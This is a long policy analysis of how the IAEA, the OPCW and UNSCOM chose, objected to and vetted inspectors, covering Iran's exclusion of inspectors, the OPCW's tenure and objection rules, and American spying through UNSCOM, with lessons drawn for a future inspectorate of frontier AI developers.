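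Ali Mozaffari, the deputy head of the judiciary, raised the possibility of trying Grossi in absentia for false reports that Iran believed had enabled the strikes. In September, the lawmaker Mahmoud Nabavian called Grossi a spy who had caused the deaths of hundreds of Iranian commanders, scientists and other citizens, according to Iran International's *Iran lawmaker calls Grossi a Mossad agent, urges arrest*. In November 2026, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, accused Grossi of relaying information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026).

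These accusations rest on the word of politicians and a newspaper. If inspectors did carry hidden chips, Iran could support the claim by letting outside experts examine one.

The charge that Grossi passes on information is harder to settle, because his job includes reporting to governments. The United States sits on the Board that receives these reports, and the agency later publishes many of them. The IAEA's report of September 2025 names the workshops where Iran made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and estimates Iran's uranium stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram. An enemy could use such details without a spy's help. Iran agreed to this kind of reporting when it accepted safeguards, but the attacks made the reporting look much more dangerous.

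In September 2026 France, Germany, Britain and the United States defended the agency, praising its "professional, independent, and impartial work" in a joint statement that the UK Government published as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). The statement was unlikely to persuade Iran, because the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear plants.

### Access since June 2025

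The agency withdrew all its inspectors from Iran by the end of June 2025 for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister agreed in Cairo in September on procedures for restarting inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution demanding regular reports on Iran's uranium. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

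The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, the agency could inspect only those of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities that were at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. It could not determine the size or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. Before the attacks, the stockpile had included an estimated 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

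Iran has given several reasons for keeping inspectors out. In August 2026 Eslami said that inspectors could not visit damaged sites until a protocol for inspections under wartime conditions was approved (Press TV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). That condition does not explain why the agency had also lost access to ten facilities outside Bushehr that the June 2025 attacks had left undamaged. Iran had given the IAEA a broader reason in February 2026, saying that continuing threats made normal inspections inconsistent with its essential security. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that Iran also feared the agency would pass classified information to its attackers.

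Iran, Russia and China have argued that inspectors would not be safe in a war zone. Grossi replied that the agency had inspected Ukrainian nuclear plants throughout the war there. This answers the safety argument, but not Iran's fear that an inspection might help an enemy choose its next target.

In November 2026, Bushehr was still the only place the agency had inspected in the previous quarter (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). At the end of the month, Iran again rejected the agency's demands and called for condemnation of the strikes (Deccan Chronicle, *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes*, 2026).

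Different inspectors would probably not have solved this problem, because Iran now distrusts the agency's leadership and the governments that receive its reports, and a new inspector would report to the same people. One hint that nationality still matters came in August 2025, when the Iranian lawmaker Alaeddin Boroujerdi said that only Russians could carry out the inspection at Bushehr, according to The Caspian Post's *Iranian MP* (2025). The agency inspected Bushehr that month but did not publish the inspectors' nationalities.

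### What free objection costs

The agency kept inspecting Iranian sites after losing inspectors in 2023. Inspectors visited Fordow on 10 June 2025 and another enrichment plant on 11 June, two days before the attacks began. They had verified all but 8 of the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in the IAEA's estimate. The remaining staff could evidently still measure what Iran showed them.

It is harder to know what the inspectors missed. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association told reporters that Iran could make more centrifuges than it had installed at its two main enrichment sites, and that there was a real risk it had moved some to a secret location, Defense One reported. An experienced enrichment specialist might notice signs of this sooner than a newcomer. But Iran had closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors in February 2021, more than two years before it removed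 the specialists, so lost access explains the gap better than lost expertise does.

Grossi's claim of severe damage is plausible but unproven. He made it as head of the agency, during a dispute, and nobody can compare the inspections that took place with the ones the excluded experts would have carried out.

The incentives are worrying even without such proof. A state may object to an inspector at any time, so one that is hiding something can wait to see which inspectors are best and then remove them. The agency can propose replacements, but they will not know the plant or its staff. Inspectors who want to keep working on a country may also hesitate to press its officials hard, although there is no evidence that this happened in Iran.

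Each objection does more damage when the pool of qualified inspectors is small. The agency had well over 100 people designated for Iran and could always fill a team, but only a small group of them had deep experience of Iran's enrichment plants. An AI inspectorate might have few people of any nationality who could judge a frontier developer's work. If the United States and China could each refuse inspectors as freely as Iran can, a few objections might leave the inspectorate with nobody qualified to send.

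## The chemical weapons inspectorate and its rules on national balance

Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can refuse an inspector without giving a reason, much as Iran can refuse one from the IAEA. But if a state has already accepted the inspector, its refusal takes effect only after 30 days and cannot block an inspection that the OPCW has already announced.

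The OPCW is probably the closest existing model for an AI inspectorate, because its inspectors enter private chemical plants whose owners worry about losing trade secrets. Leklem and Maheshwari think AI would be harder to inspect, because the same computer chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use. This slightly overstates the difference, since the convention bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose (Arms Control Law, *What is a chemical weapon? When is chlorine a chemical weapon?*, 2018). Chlorine, for example, is legal at a waterworks but illegal in a bomb, so the agency already has some practice with materials that usually have peaceful uses.

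### Who the inspectors are

The OPCW has about 100 inspectors. It once had nearly 200, according to CBRNE Central's undated profile, *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*. The OPCW's *Annual Report on the Composition of the Technical Secretariat* (2022) lists 89 professional staff from 33 countries in its inspection division in February 2022. Nine were from India, seven each from Brazil and Zimbabwe, six from the United States, three from China and one from Russia.

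No country has a quota of staff posts. The Chemical Weapons Convention repeats the UN Charter's rule that staff be hired primarily on merit, with due regard to recruiting from as wide a geographical area as possible, and adds that only citizens of member states may serve. A panel of staff draws up a shortlist for each professional post, and the Director-General makes the appointment.

The mix has changed. The table compares the 2022 figures for professional staff across the whole agency with those in the OPCW's *Implementation of the Tenure Policy* (2010).

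| | February 2010 | February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional staff | 326 | 231 |
| Americans | 22 (6.7%) | 17 (7.4%) |
| Chinese | 17 (5.2%) | 10 (4.3%) |
| Russians | 17 (5.2%) | 5 (2.2%) |
| Western Europe and Others group, which includes the United States | 39% | 48% |

The number of Russians fell much faster than the staff as a whole. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine cannot explain this, because the second count took place nine days before it. Russians were also interested in working at the agency. They sent it at least 105 applications for professional posts in 2021, although some of those may have been for language jobs. Whatever the cause, Russian officials can cite these numbers if they want to call the agency Western.

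In 2023 the members set up a working group on the problem under Chile's ambassador, with Canada and Iran among the countries coordinating regional views. According to the OPCW's *Report by the Chairperson of the Working Group on Geographical Representation* (2023), the group proposed more outreach to under-represented regions, money for junior staff from those regions, and attention to geography at each step of hiring, but it did not propose quotas. In November 2025 the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs was still calling on members to carry out the plan.

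### The seven-year limit

In July 1999 the members adopted a staff regulation that made the OPCW a "non-career organisation" and limited service to seven years, according to a later OPCW decision (2003). The limit covers nearly all professional staff except those in language services.

One argument for the limit is that regular vacancies give more countries a chance at a post. Another is that inspectors who visit the same plants for decades may grow too close to the people who run them. The limit also shortens the stay of anyone a government has planted on the staff.

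The OPCW's numbers give little support to the first argument. Between 2010 and 2022 the limit created many vacancies, yet the Western share of the staff rose. The second argument is stronger, but inspectors who know they must leave will be looking for another job, perhaps with their own government or a company they have inspected, and they may not want to offend either.

The main argument against the seven-year limit is that the inspectorate loses expertise. An inspectorate of 100 with this limit has to replace about 14 people a year even if nobody resigns. In the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), the Director-General reported that 11 new inspectors had completed training over the past year, and that the limit made it hard to keep the right balance of technical skills.

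The members have kept the principle but made more and more exceptions to it. In 2006 they let the Director-General extend some contracts until April 2012, calling this a "one-time measure, which does not set a precedent for the future" (OPCW, *Future Implementation of the Tenure Policy*, 2006). They used the same phrase when they amended the exception in 2011 (OPCW, 2011). In 2023 they allowed extensions of up to three years for as many as ten people.

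The agency can now also rehire people who have left. In November 2024, its members renewed an arrangement for rehiring former inspectors to preserve knowledge of chemical weapons, according to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). A separate decision in March 2025 lets other former staff return for a second seven years, normally after three years away (OPCW, 2025). They can return only once, and no more than 20 can hold posts on these terms at any time. The Director-General reported that rehiring inspectors had noticeably improved the agency's work.

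An AI inspectorate might lose less than the OPCW from a limit like this. Few people outside the OPCW have handled nerve agents, and knowledge of them stays useful for a long time. By contrast, Leklem and Maheshwari put the cycle of change in AI at 6 to 24 months. An engineer who left a frontier AI developer seven years earlier could be badly out of date, so some turnover would be useful, though finding replacements would be difficult.

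### The 30-day delay

The rules for accepting inspectors are in Part II of the convention's Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site publishes as the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The agency sends every member the same list of proposed inspectors, with their names, nationalities, ranks, qualifications and professional experience. Each state has 30 days after acknowledging the list to refuse anyone on it in writing. If it does not, the inspectors count as designated.

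A state's refusal of an inspector applies only on territory it controls, so the inspector can still work elsewhere. If a plant belongs to one member but is located in another, both must have accepted the inspector.

A state can also object at any time to an inspector it has already accepted. The objection takes effect 30 days after the agency receives it. But once the agency has announced an inspection and named the team, the state may not seek to remove anyone from that team.

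These two rules protect an inspector who has found something suspicious. If an inspector notices an odd reading at a plant in May and the government objects to that inspector on 1 June, the inspector remains designated until 1 July. The agency can send the same person back before then, and the government has no right to stop it. The IAEA's model agreement has no waiting period, so Iran could remove experienced enrichment specialists while their work was still under way.

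Because of the delay, a state with good evidence that an inspector is a spy may have to accept that person for another month. The state can limit the damage, because it is allowed to have its officials accompany the inspectors everywhere and to cover equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

A government that plans ahead can get around the delay by refusing the best specialists when their names first appear, or by objecting to them when no inspection is due. If refusals leave too few inspectors, the Director-General can only refer the matter to the Executive Council, which has 41 member states, a remedy about as weak as the IAEA's.

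A state can also keep an inspector out without formally objecting, by being slow to issue a visa. Each member must give every designated inspector a multiple-entry visa valid for at least two years. By the end of May 2025, 144 of the 193 members had issued or promised such visas, or did not require one, according to the OPCW. Another 29 gave visas for a year or less, and 20 had not replied or had sent incomplete information.

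American law on chemical inspectors is more flexible than the nuclear statute, which bars certain nationalities outright. Under the 1998 act that implements the chemical convention, the president decides whether to object to each inspector, and the courts cannot review that decision. The president must give great weight to a reasonable belief that the person has been involved in terrorism, or would endanger national security or the country's economic well-being.

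The act does not exclude any nationality outright. In 1997 the Senate considered making the president reject inspectors from countries that supported terrorism or had violated American non-proliferation law, but it removed that condition before approving the convention. A president can still refuse every inspector from a particular country, one at a time. The reference to economic well-being would cover a fear of industrial espionage.

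### When one state accuses another

Any member can demand a challenge inspection of another. The rules for these inspections are stricter than for routine ones because the result could amount to a finding of guilt. Under Part X of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the Director-General chooses the team from a special list of experienced inspectors, whom states have had the same chance to refuse as they have for routine inspectors. No national of the accusing state or the inspected state may be on the team.

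If the United States had accused China in 2022, the rule would have excluded nine of the inspection division's 89 professional staff, and the agency could easily have sent a team without them. But under an AI agreement between only the United States and China, the same rule would exclude every inspector except nationals of third countries.

The rule does not extend to allies. A team sent to China at the request of the United States could lawfully consist of Australians, Britons and Canadians. China could avoid this only if the Director-General chose a more balanced team or if it had already refused some of those inspectors. It would learn the names at least 12 hours before the team arrived, too late to object.

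The accusing state may send an observer, who can be one of its own nationals or a citizen of a third country. Under Article IX of the convention, the inspected state should normally accept the observer. It can refuse, but the final report must then record the refusal.

The observer arrives at the same point of entry as the team and can contact the accusing state's embassy throughout the visit. The inspectors must keep the observer informed of their findings and consider the observer's recommendations, but need not follow them. The inspected state decides how much of the site the observer may see. The accusing state pays all the costs.

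This is a sensible compromise. The accusing state has its own representative nearby, so it does not have to rely entirely on the inspectors' honesty, and because that representative does not write the report, other countries do not have to trust the accusing state. But the arrangement does little to ease the inspected state's fear of spying, since that state may have to admit a rival's official who can call their embassy from the site.

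Nobody knows how well this would work, because no state requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention, and Cuba accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for an inspection.

The procedure gives an accuser reasons to hesitate. The request must include the information behind the suspicion, which could expose an intelligence source. The inspected state may get only 12 hours' notice of the site, but it can keep inspectors outside the perimeter for up to 108 hours after they land in the country. A cheating state would therefore have about five days to clean up. If the inspectors found nothing, the accuser would be embarrassed and the cheating state would have a clean report.

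While they wait, the inspectors can watch the exits and check vehicles such as trucks. They are not allowed to search people or private cars leaving the site. That may be acceptable when the evidence is a production line or a tank of chemicals, but it would be a serious gap at an AI developer, where someone could carry a model out on a storage drive.

The reluctance to accuse a great power's client, which Leklem and Maheshwari noted, may be another reason. Members have also found less confrontational ways to investigate. The OPCW lists special missions to Syria, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and several other countries, carried out under the convention or under decisions by its members. These missions have dealt with some of the most serious allegations, so the rule on nationality has never been tested in a real dispute between an accuser and an accused.

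### Keeping companies' secrets

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the convention, classes information as confidential if the state that supplied it says so or if the Director-General thinks releasing it could do harm. Staff may see it only if they need it for their work. Inspectors must not record anything they happen to notice that is unrelated to compliance, and a plant can keep sensitive photographs and plans locked up on site.

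Everyone on the staff signs a secrecy agreement that lasts for their employment and five years afterwards. The annex also forbids disclosure after they leave, with no end date. A company may use a chemical process for decades, so five years is a short time to keep it secret, but it would be long for most AI techniques if Leklem and Maheshwari are right about how quickly the field changes.

The annex covers office staff as well as inspectors. The agency must notify a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see that state's confidential information. An AI inspectorate would need a similar rule, because an analyst at headquarters could learn as much from a developer's files as an inspector could on a visit.

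Agreements written for each plant provide much of the protection during routine visits. These specify which areas inspectors may enter, how they take samples and which records they may see. The American regulations that implement the convention, for example, list an attachment on photography and, if the inspected state asks for it, an annex on its procedures for controlling information.

In a challenge inspection, managed access lets the inspected state remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. The state can limit sample analysis to whether a banned chemical is present, so that the inspectors do not learn the rest of a company's recipe. It can also have the inspectors pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of showing them every building. In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation.

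Only some of this would work at an AI developer. A chemist can often test for a nerve agent without learning what else the plant makes, but AI inspectors have no simple equivalent of a test for one forbidden substance. The computers a company would most want to log off are also probably the ones the inspectors have come to examine.

If someone leaks a secret, the Director-General must investigate, can discipline the employee and, in a serious case, can waive the person's immunity from prosecution. A special commission considers disputes between a state and the OPCW. But the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a company could not recover its losses from it. A frontier AI developer with billions of dollars at stake might find that hard to accept.

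### Two security failures

In April 2018 the OPCW was dealing with two cases that involved Russia. It was confirming the identity of the nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. It was also preparing to investigate an attack in Syria, Russia's ally.

On 13 April Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the agency's headquarters in The Hague. The Dutch government said the men had entered on diplomatic passports and had equipment for breaking into the agency's wireless network in the boot of a hired car. It expelled them and, in October, made the case public. Dutch officials also said the men had planned to travel on to a laboratory in Spiez, Switzerland, that worked for the OPCW. Russia denied any wrongdoing, described the trip as routine and accused Western governments of spy mania.

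Staff vetting could not have prevented this operation, because the four men did not work for the OPCW and the Dutch account does not mention an accomplice inside. Dutch counterintelligence stopped it. An AI inspectorate would need a host country that could do the same, and both rivals would have to trust that country not to spy on the inspectorate.

The day after the expulsions, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly named Spiez as one of the laboratories that had analysed the Salisbury samples. Arms Control Law called this disclosure of a laboratory's identity unprecedented. Vetting the OPCW's staff does not protect against disclosures by a member government.

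The second failure came from inside the inspectorate. On 7 April 2018 an attack on Douma, a rebel-held town in Syria, killed about 43 people and injured more than 500 (Greengarden 2020, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). In March 2019 an OPCW fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon.

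Later that year an internal engineering assessment and correspondence became public. The assessment suggested that people had probably placed the gas cylinders at the scene by hand, which would have undermined the case that a Syrian government helicopter dropped them. Two former inspectors said managers had suppressed or distorted evidence. Russia and Syria used their claims to attack the report.

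The OPCW stood by its conclusions. An internal inquiry found in February 2020 that both men had breached their duty of confidentiality. The Director-General said they had limited roles in the investigation, lacked much of the later evidence and could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. In January 2023 another OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders.

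Vetting probably would not have stopped these leaks. It is designed to find divided loyalties, debts and other sources of pressure. The two men said they acted because they thought the science was wrong, and the OPCW did not accuse them of working for a government. A background check years earlier could hardly have predicted a professional quarrel over Douma. The threat of discipline is also weaker once someone has left the organisation.

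A better way to handle dissent might have helped more. Part II of the Verification Annex lets inspectors who disagree with their colleagues attach their observations to the inspection report. If the Douma mission had published a dissent with a reply, the two men would have had less reason to go outside the agency. Russia would still have quoted the dissent, but other governments could have read the reply alongside it.

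## The UN inspectors in Iraq and American spying

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had no right to refuse weapons inspectors. The UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM's inspectors could go anywhere without notice. Iraqi officials complained from the first year that the American inspectors were spies, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that some Americans working for UNSCOM had been spying.

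### Specialists on loan

Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who was UNSCOM's first chairman, had to build the commission from nothing. Charles Duelfer, his American deputy from 1993, said in *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000) that the first staff did not even have maps.

UNSCOM's chairman or deputy requested specialists by writing to a country's mission in New York, either naming a person or describing the skills required. The government then sent someone on secondment, a loan in which it normally went on paying the person's salary.

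In *Yale-UN Oral History Interview*, Ewen Buchanan (2001), UNSCOM's British spokesman, says he got his job when UNSCOM asked the Foreign Office for a candidate and the Foreign Office offered to pay him, even though he no longer worked there. The UN paid salaries only to support staff, such as secretaries and travel clerks, but gave inspectors about $100 a day for hotels and other local costs.

Governments lent equipment too. France gave protective suits, Britain computers, and the United States laboratory equipment. German crews flew the helicopters at first. The United States also flew a U-2 surveillance plane over Iraq for UNSCOM. Duelfer understood that these flights cost the United States about $7 million a year.

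Borrowing from governments was fast and cheap. Buchanan said that getting a photocopier through the UN's purchasing system could take six months, whereas a friendly government could deliver computers the next day. The low cost mattered because UNSCOM had no regular UN budget and Ekeus spent much of his time raising money.

Inspectors promised to take no instructions from outside the UN and not to share information without permission. In *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, Jonathan Tucker (1996) drew on his service as an UNSCOM inspector and judged that national interests still influenced many inspectors, "if only unconsciously". Crossette (1999) wrote in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* that UNSCOM had no means of checking the experts it borrowed, and that many people assumed some had worked in intelligence. Duelfer told her that this was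 unavoidable, since "the Red Cross doesn't have chemical weapons experts".

In his own interview, Duelfer was asked how much of what UNSCOM learned had gone back to governments through their nationals on the staff. He answered, "Frankly, a lot."

### How many Americans there were

In October 1997 Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, sent the Security Council lists of the Americans who had worked for UNSCOM. They are attached to his letter in Hamdoon (1997), *Letter dated 29 October 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*. One list has 176 names of Americans who had worked at the Baghdad monitoring centre since 1994, and another has more than 500 names from operations since 1991. The longer list is unreliable because it repeats some names, including Duelfer's, which appears twice in a row.

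Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekeus that July, said Iraq's list of "Americans" to be expelled included Britons, Canadians and Danes. He gave his own figures at two press conferences, which the UN summarised in *UNSCOM Press Briefing* (United Nations, 1997) and a second briefing note (United Nations, 1997). The last two rows of the table come from *Letter dated 12 January 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (United Nations, 1998), which includes both sides' accounts of one inspection team.

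| Source of the count | Group | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Butler, October 1997 | About 100 full-time staff in Baghdad | 10 |
| Butler, November 1997 | 180 staff in New York, Baghdad and Bahrain | 14% |
| Iraq, October 1997 | Important posts at the New York headquarters | 12 |
| Iraq, January 1998 | 16 people who flew in for an inspection | 9 |
| Butler, January 1998 | All 44 people, from 17 countries, on that inspection | Not given |

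Both sides could defend their numbers. Americans were a small minority of the whole staff. Chileans were the largest group, at 22 percent, probably because Chile had taken over the helicopters. But Americans held several of the most important posts, including deputy chairman and director of operations. Duelfer said people had seen the deputy's job as an American position from the start.

Buchanan acknowledged a bias towards "western Anglo-Saxon teams". He explained that those governments had the experts and were willing to lend them, while many other governments refused. Tucker's list of the ten main countries that lent experts supports him, as Russia is the only non-Western country on it. China offered no experts until Butler took over.

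### The expulsion of 1997

In his letter, Aziz announced that Iraq would no longer deal with Americans in any UNSCOM activity on its territory and gave them a week to leave. He argued that the United States wanted to overthrow Iraq's government and keep sanctions in place whatever the inspectors found, so its nationals could not be impartial. He asked for leading posts for the Security Council's other permanent members and offered to let teams from those countries search for hidden weapons.

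The complaint about American aims had some basis. Duelfer himself recalled that the United States wanted more than disarmament before it would agree to lift the embargo on Iraqi oil.

On 12 November the Security Council condemned Iraq's conditions and restricted travel by Iraqi officials who had obstructed the inspectors, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. The next day Iraq expelled the six American inspectors in the country. Butler withdrew almost everyone else, saying, "We will not accept this illegal separation of nationalities" (Los Angeles Times' *Baghdad Expels Americans; U.N. Team Pulls Out*).

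Butler called the dispute over nationality "a red herring". He said that if he replaced his whole staff with honest scientists from other countries, they would reach the same conclusions from the same data. This is a fair answer to the charge of partiality but not to the charge of espionage, because a scientist can analyse the data honestly and still report to an intelligence service.

Iraq readmitted the Americans a week after expelling them, and discussions about UNSCOM's composition followed immediately, Inter Press Service reported. Russia had helped settle the crisis. At an emergency meeting of UNSCOM's commissioners, the Russian member proposed five deputy chairmen, one from each permanent member of the Security Council, but the commissioners did not agree.

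In January 1998 Iraq stopped a team led by Scott Ritter, demanding equal participation by the permanent members of the Security Council. Ritter's background made him easy to object to. In an oral history interview, Ritter (1998) described himself as a former Marine intelligence officer who had carried out inspections under the INF Treaty. That was no problem in the Soviet Union, where American inspectors openly worked for Washington, but in Iraq he was supposed to work only for the UN.

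Russia wanted the Security Council to call for more nationalities on the teams, but other members refused, according to RFE/RL. Later that year Russia and France added "political advisers" to UNSCOM's permanent staff. Colleagues from other countries told Crossette that the advisers were there to watch and influence the work.

### The eavesdropping that UNSCOM's leaders knew about

In 1995 Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of many of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq feared what he would reveal and handed over a mass of documents. UNSCOM learned how much it had missed and concluded that Iraqi security units were still moving forbidden material to hide it. UNSCOM began listening to the radio messages that directed these movements, using equipment the United States had supplied at its request.

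The Washington Post and the Boston Globe disclosed this operation in January 1999. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the United States gave Butler and Duelfer the parts of the messages relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. The newspapers reported that information on Saddam Hussein's security services had helped Washington choose targets for the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998.

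The Clinton administration confirmed that it had supplied the equipment and pointed out that UN resolutions called on governments to help UNSCOM with intelligence. It blamed Iraq for using the same organisations to protect its weapons and its president. One official described the extra information as "a kind of windfall".

Ekeus told Crossette that he had foreseen this difficulty, because the troops who moved the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein. An inspectorate that followed the weapons would inevitably learn about his protection. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, in which the information that exposes cheating also helps an attacker. UNSCOM had asked for the operation, but it seriously damaged Iraq's security because Iraq's enemy received that information and bombed the country.

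### The eavesdropping that they did not know about

A more damaging Washington Post story in March 1999, *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999), reported that the United States had also used UNSCOM's cameras as cover for spying on the Iraqi army.

UNSCOM's cameras monitored more than 300 factories, laboratories and other sites. For the first three years they recorded on tapes, which inspectors drove out to collect. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The United States lent the technicians who installed and maintained the system. According to Gellman, the technicians were intelligence operatives, and the relay stations they built also intercepted messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. At least two of them worked for the CIA's clandestine service.

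American officials hid this from Ekeus and Butler. One explained that Washington did not want its access to depend on "a multinational body that might or might not continue to operate". But Gellman's sources said the CIA told Duelfer, so that headquarters staff would not get in the way. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls.

The system's main designer told UNSCOM so little about his work that he clashed repeatedly with its director of operations, James Moore, an American air force colonel. Washington eventually recalled Moore. Gellman does not say why, so the recall may have been unrelated to the quarrel. Still, UNSCOM depended on a government that could remove one of its senior managers at will.

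The intercepted messages were of little use for disarmament. One UNSCOM inspector told Gellman that the inspectors had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps. American officials had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control, but thought that discovery was unlikely and that the stakes in Iraq justified the risk. They may have been too confident, since an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed unusual transmissions and suggested to Tehran that the Americans were eavesdropping from the UN's headquarters in the city. Britain intercepted the agent's message and in May 1997 asked the Americans for an explanation, which they did not provide.

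### Whether the story is true

Ekeus doubted it. He said that the relay stations stood outdoors under Iraqi control, and that Iraqi counterintelligence officers kept taking them apart and would have noticed anything that did not belong. He added that he had always opposed such spying, and that in 1991 he had stopped American team leaders from reporting their findings directly to Washington.

Butler's spokesman said that he knew nothing of the matter. According to Gellman, Butler said privately that if the reports were true, he and Ekeus had "been played for suckers".

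The American government at first denied the spying but later stopped doing so. In January a senior official told reporters that everyone it sent to UNSCOM worked for UNSCOM, although officials debriefed them afterwards. In February a State Department spokesman called the charges of espionage "unfathomable" except as propaganda for Saddam Hussein. Shortly before Gellman's article appeared, the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department declined to repeat any categorical denial. James Rubin of the State Department would neither confirm nor deny the spying. He argued that Iraq was in any case no precedent, because other countries accept arms control voluntarily.

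Gellman relied on anonymous government employees and on documents that others cannot examine. Even so, his account is probably right in outline, because it is detailed and officials who had denied the general charge in February would not deny the specific one. The government also asked Gellman to withhold the names of the designer and two technicians, which would be a strange request if they were ordinary engineers. Ekeus's objection shows that the Iraqis had a chance to find the equipment, but they may have missed it.

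The spying was only one of the reasons the inspections ended. Iraq had already banned weapons inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October. It let the inspectors return in November but obstructed them, and UNSCOM left for good just before the December bombing. Duelfer thought UNSCOM had been likely to fail from the beginning, because a determined government can outlast a coalition trying to coerce it. By 1998 Russia, France and China wanted to move from disarmament to monitoring.

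The revelations made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. Iraq had been making the same accusation for years, and American newspapers now supported it with American sources. In February 1999 Butler announced that he would not seek another term, and in December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

### Whether UNSCOM needed foreign intelligence

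Defenders of the relationship with Washington could reply that inspectors have to know where to look. Iraq's first declarations were incomplete and misleading, and UNSCOM had no sources of its own. Tucker gives an example from June 1991, when American analysts could not explain huge saucer-shaped objects in pictures of Iraq. A human source helped an IAEA team recognise them as magnets for enriching uranium, and so uncover an undeclared part of Iraq's nuclear programme.

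This need lessened over time. By 1995, Duelfer said, UNSCOM was "way ahead" of the United States and every other government in its overall knowledge of Iraq's activities. Some of its best work relied on commercial records and staff expertise. It learned from suppliers and from data in Iraq that the country had bought tons of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. Hospitals, by comparison, buy it by the kilogram. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme. UNSCOM might have discovered the programme sooner if it had employed a full-time biologist before 1994.

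The later eavesdropping seems to have achieved less. Duelfer said that even with excellent information about a building, inspectors would find guards blocking the door and would have no proof to show the Security Council. After the 2003 invasion, American-led searchers found no stockpiles of the forbidden weapons.

UNSCOM therefore had good reason to accept tips, photographs and technical advice. It had to share some information with governments in the process, because they needed to know what they were being asked about. Russian experts asked to assess an Iraqi missile engine, for example, would want to see it. But an inspectorate can limit such exchanges to what the question requires and have its leaders approve them. None of this justifies the secret use of the cameras, which UNSCOM neither authorised nor benefited from.

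### UN contracts for UNMOVIC

Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that a panel led by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim recommended in March 1999 that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible. The panel was hardly hostile to UNSCOM, since 14 of its 20 members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA.

UNMOVIC's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, followed this advice in a plan published as document S/2000/292 (United Nations (2000)). The UN would pay most of the staff, who would be subject to the Charter's ban on taking instructions from governments. UNMOVIC would recruit them from as many countries as possible and train them in technical matters and Iraqi culture. It would also keep a list of specialists who had completed its training, and give them UN contracts when it needed extra inspectors. It could use experts paid by governments only in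 special circumstances and with Blix's express approval.

Money became less of an obstacle to UNSCOM paying its own staff from 1996, when it began receiving 0.8 percent of the revenue from Iraqi oil sold under UN supervision. Buchanan said that it came to take in much more than it spent.

The change also made it harder to keep experienced inspectors. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and those who remained on government contracts had to compete for the new posts. Tucker had found that people who had served on several inspections were especially valuable, because evidence at a factory with both civilian and military uses often lay in small details. The UN could train newcomers but could not quickly replace years of experience in Iraq.

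Duelfer also questioned whether UN contracts made staff more trustworthy. If a seconded inspector misused information, UNSCOM could call the inspector's government and have the inspector sent home within two days. Dismissing a UN employee was much harder. Duelfer said it had been confirmed "beyond all possible doubt" that one person on the UN payroll was also taking money from Iraq. But the evidence in such cases might come from a defector, and the employee could deny everything on appeal. Managers could only move such employees away from sensitive work.

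He was right about dismissal, and an inspectorate that hires its own staff needs a procedure for removing someone on secret evidence. But sending a seconded inspector home works only if the inspector acted alone, because a government that ordered the spying can send a replacement with the same orders.

By October 2002 the British government could say only that "as far as we are aware" seven Britons worked full-time for UNMOVIC. It told Parliament that UNMOVIC did not have to tell it when hiring British nationals (Hansard, 2002). Under UNSCOM, the Foreign Office had chosen some of the British staff itself.

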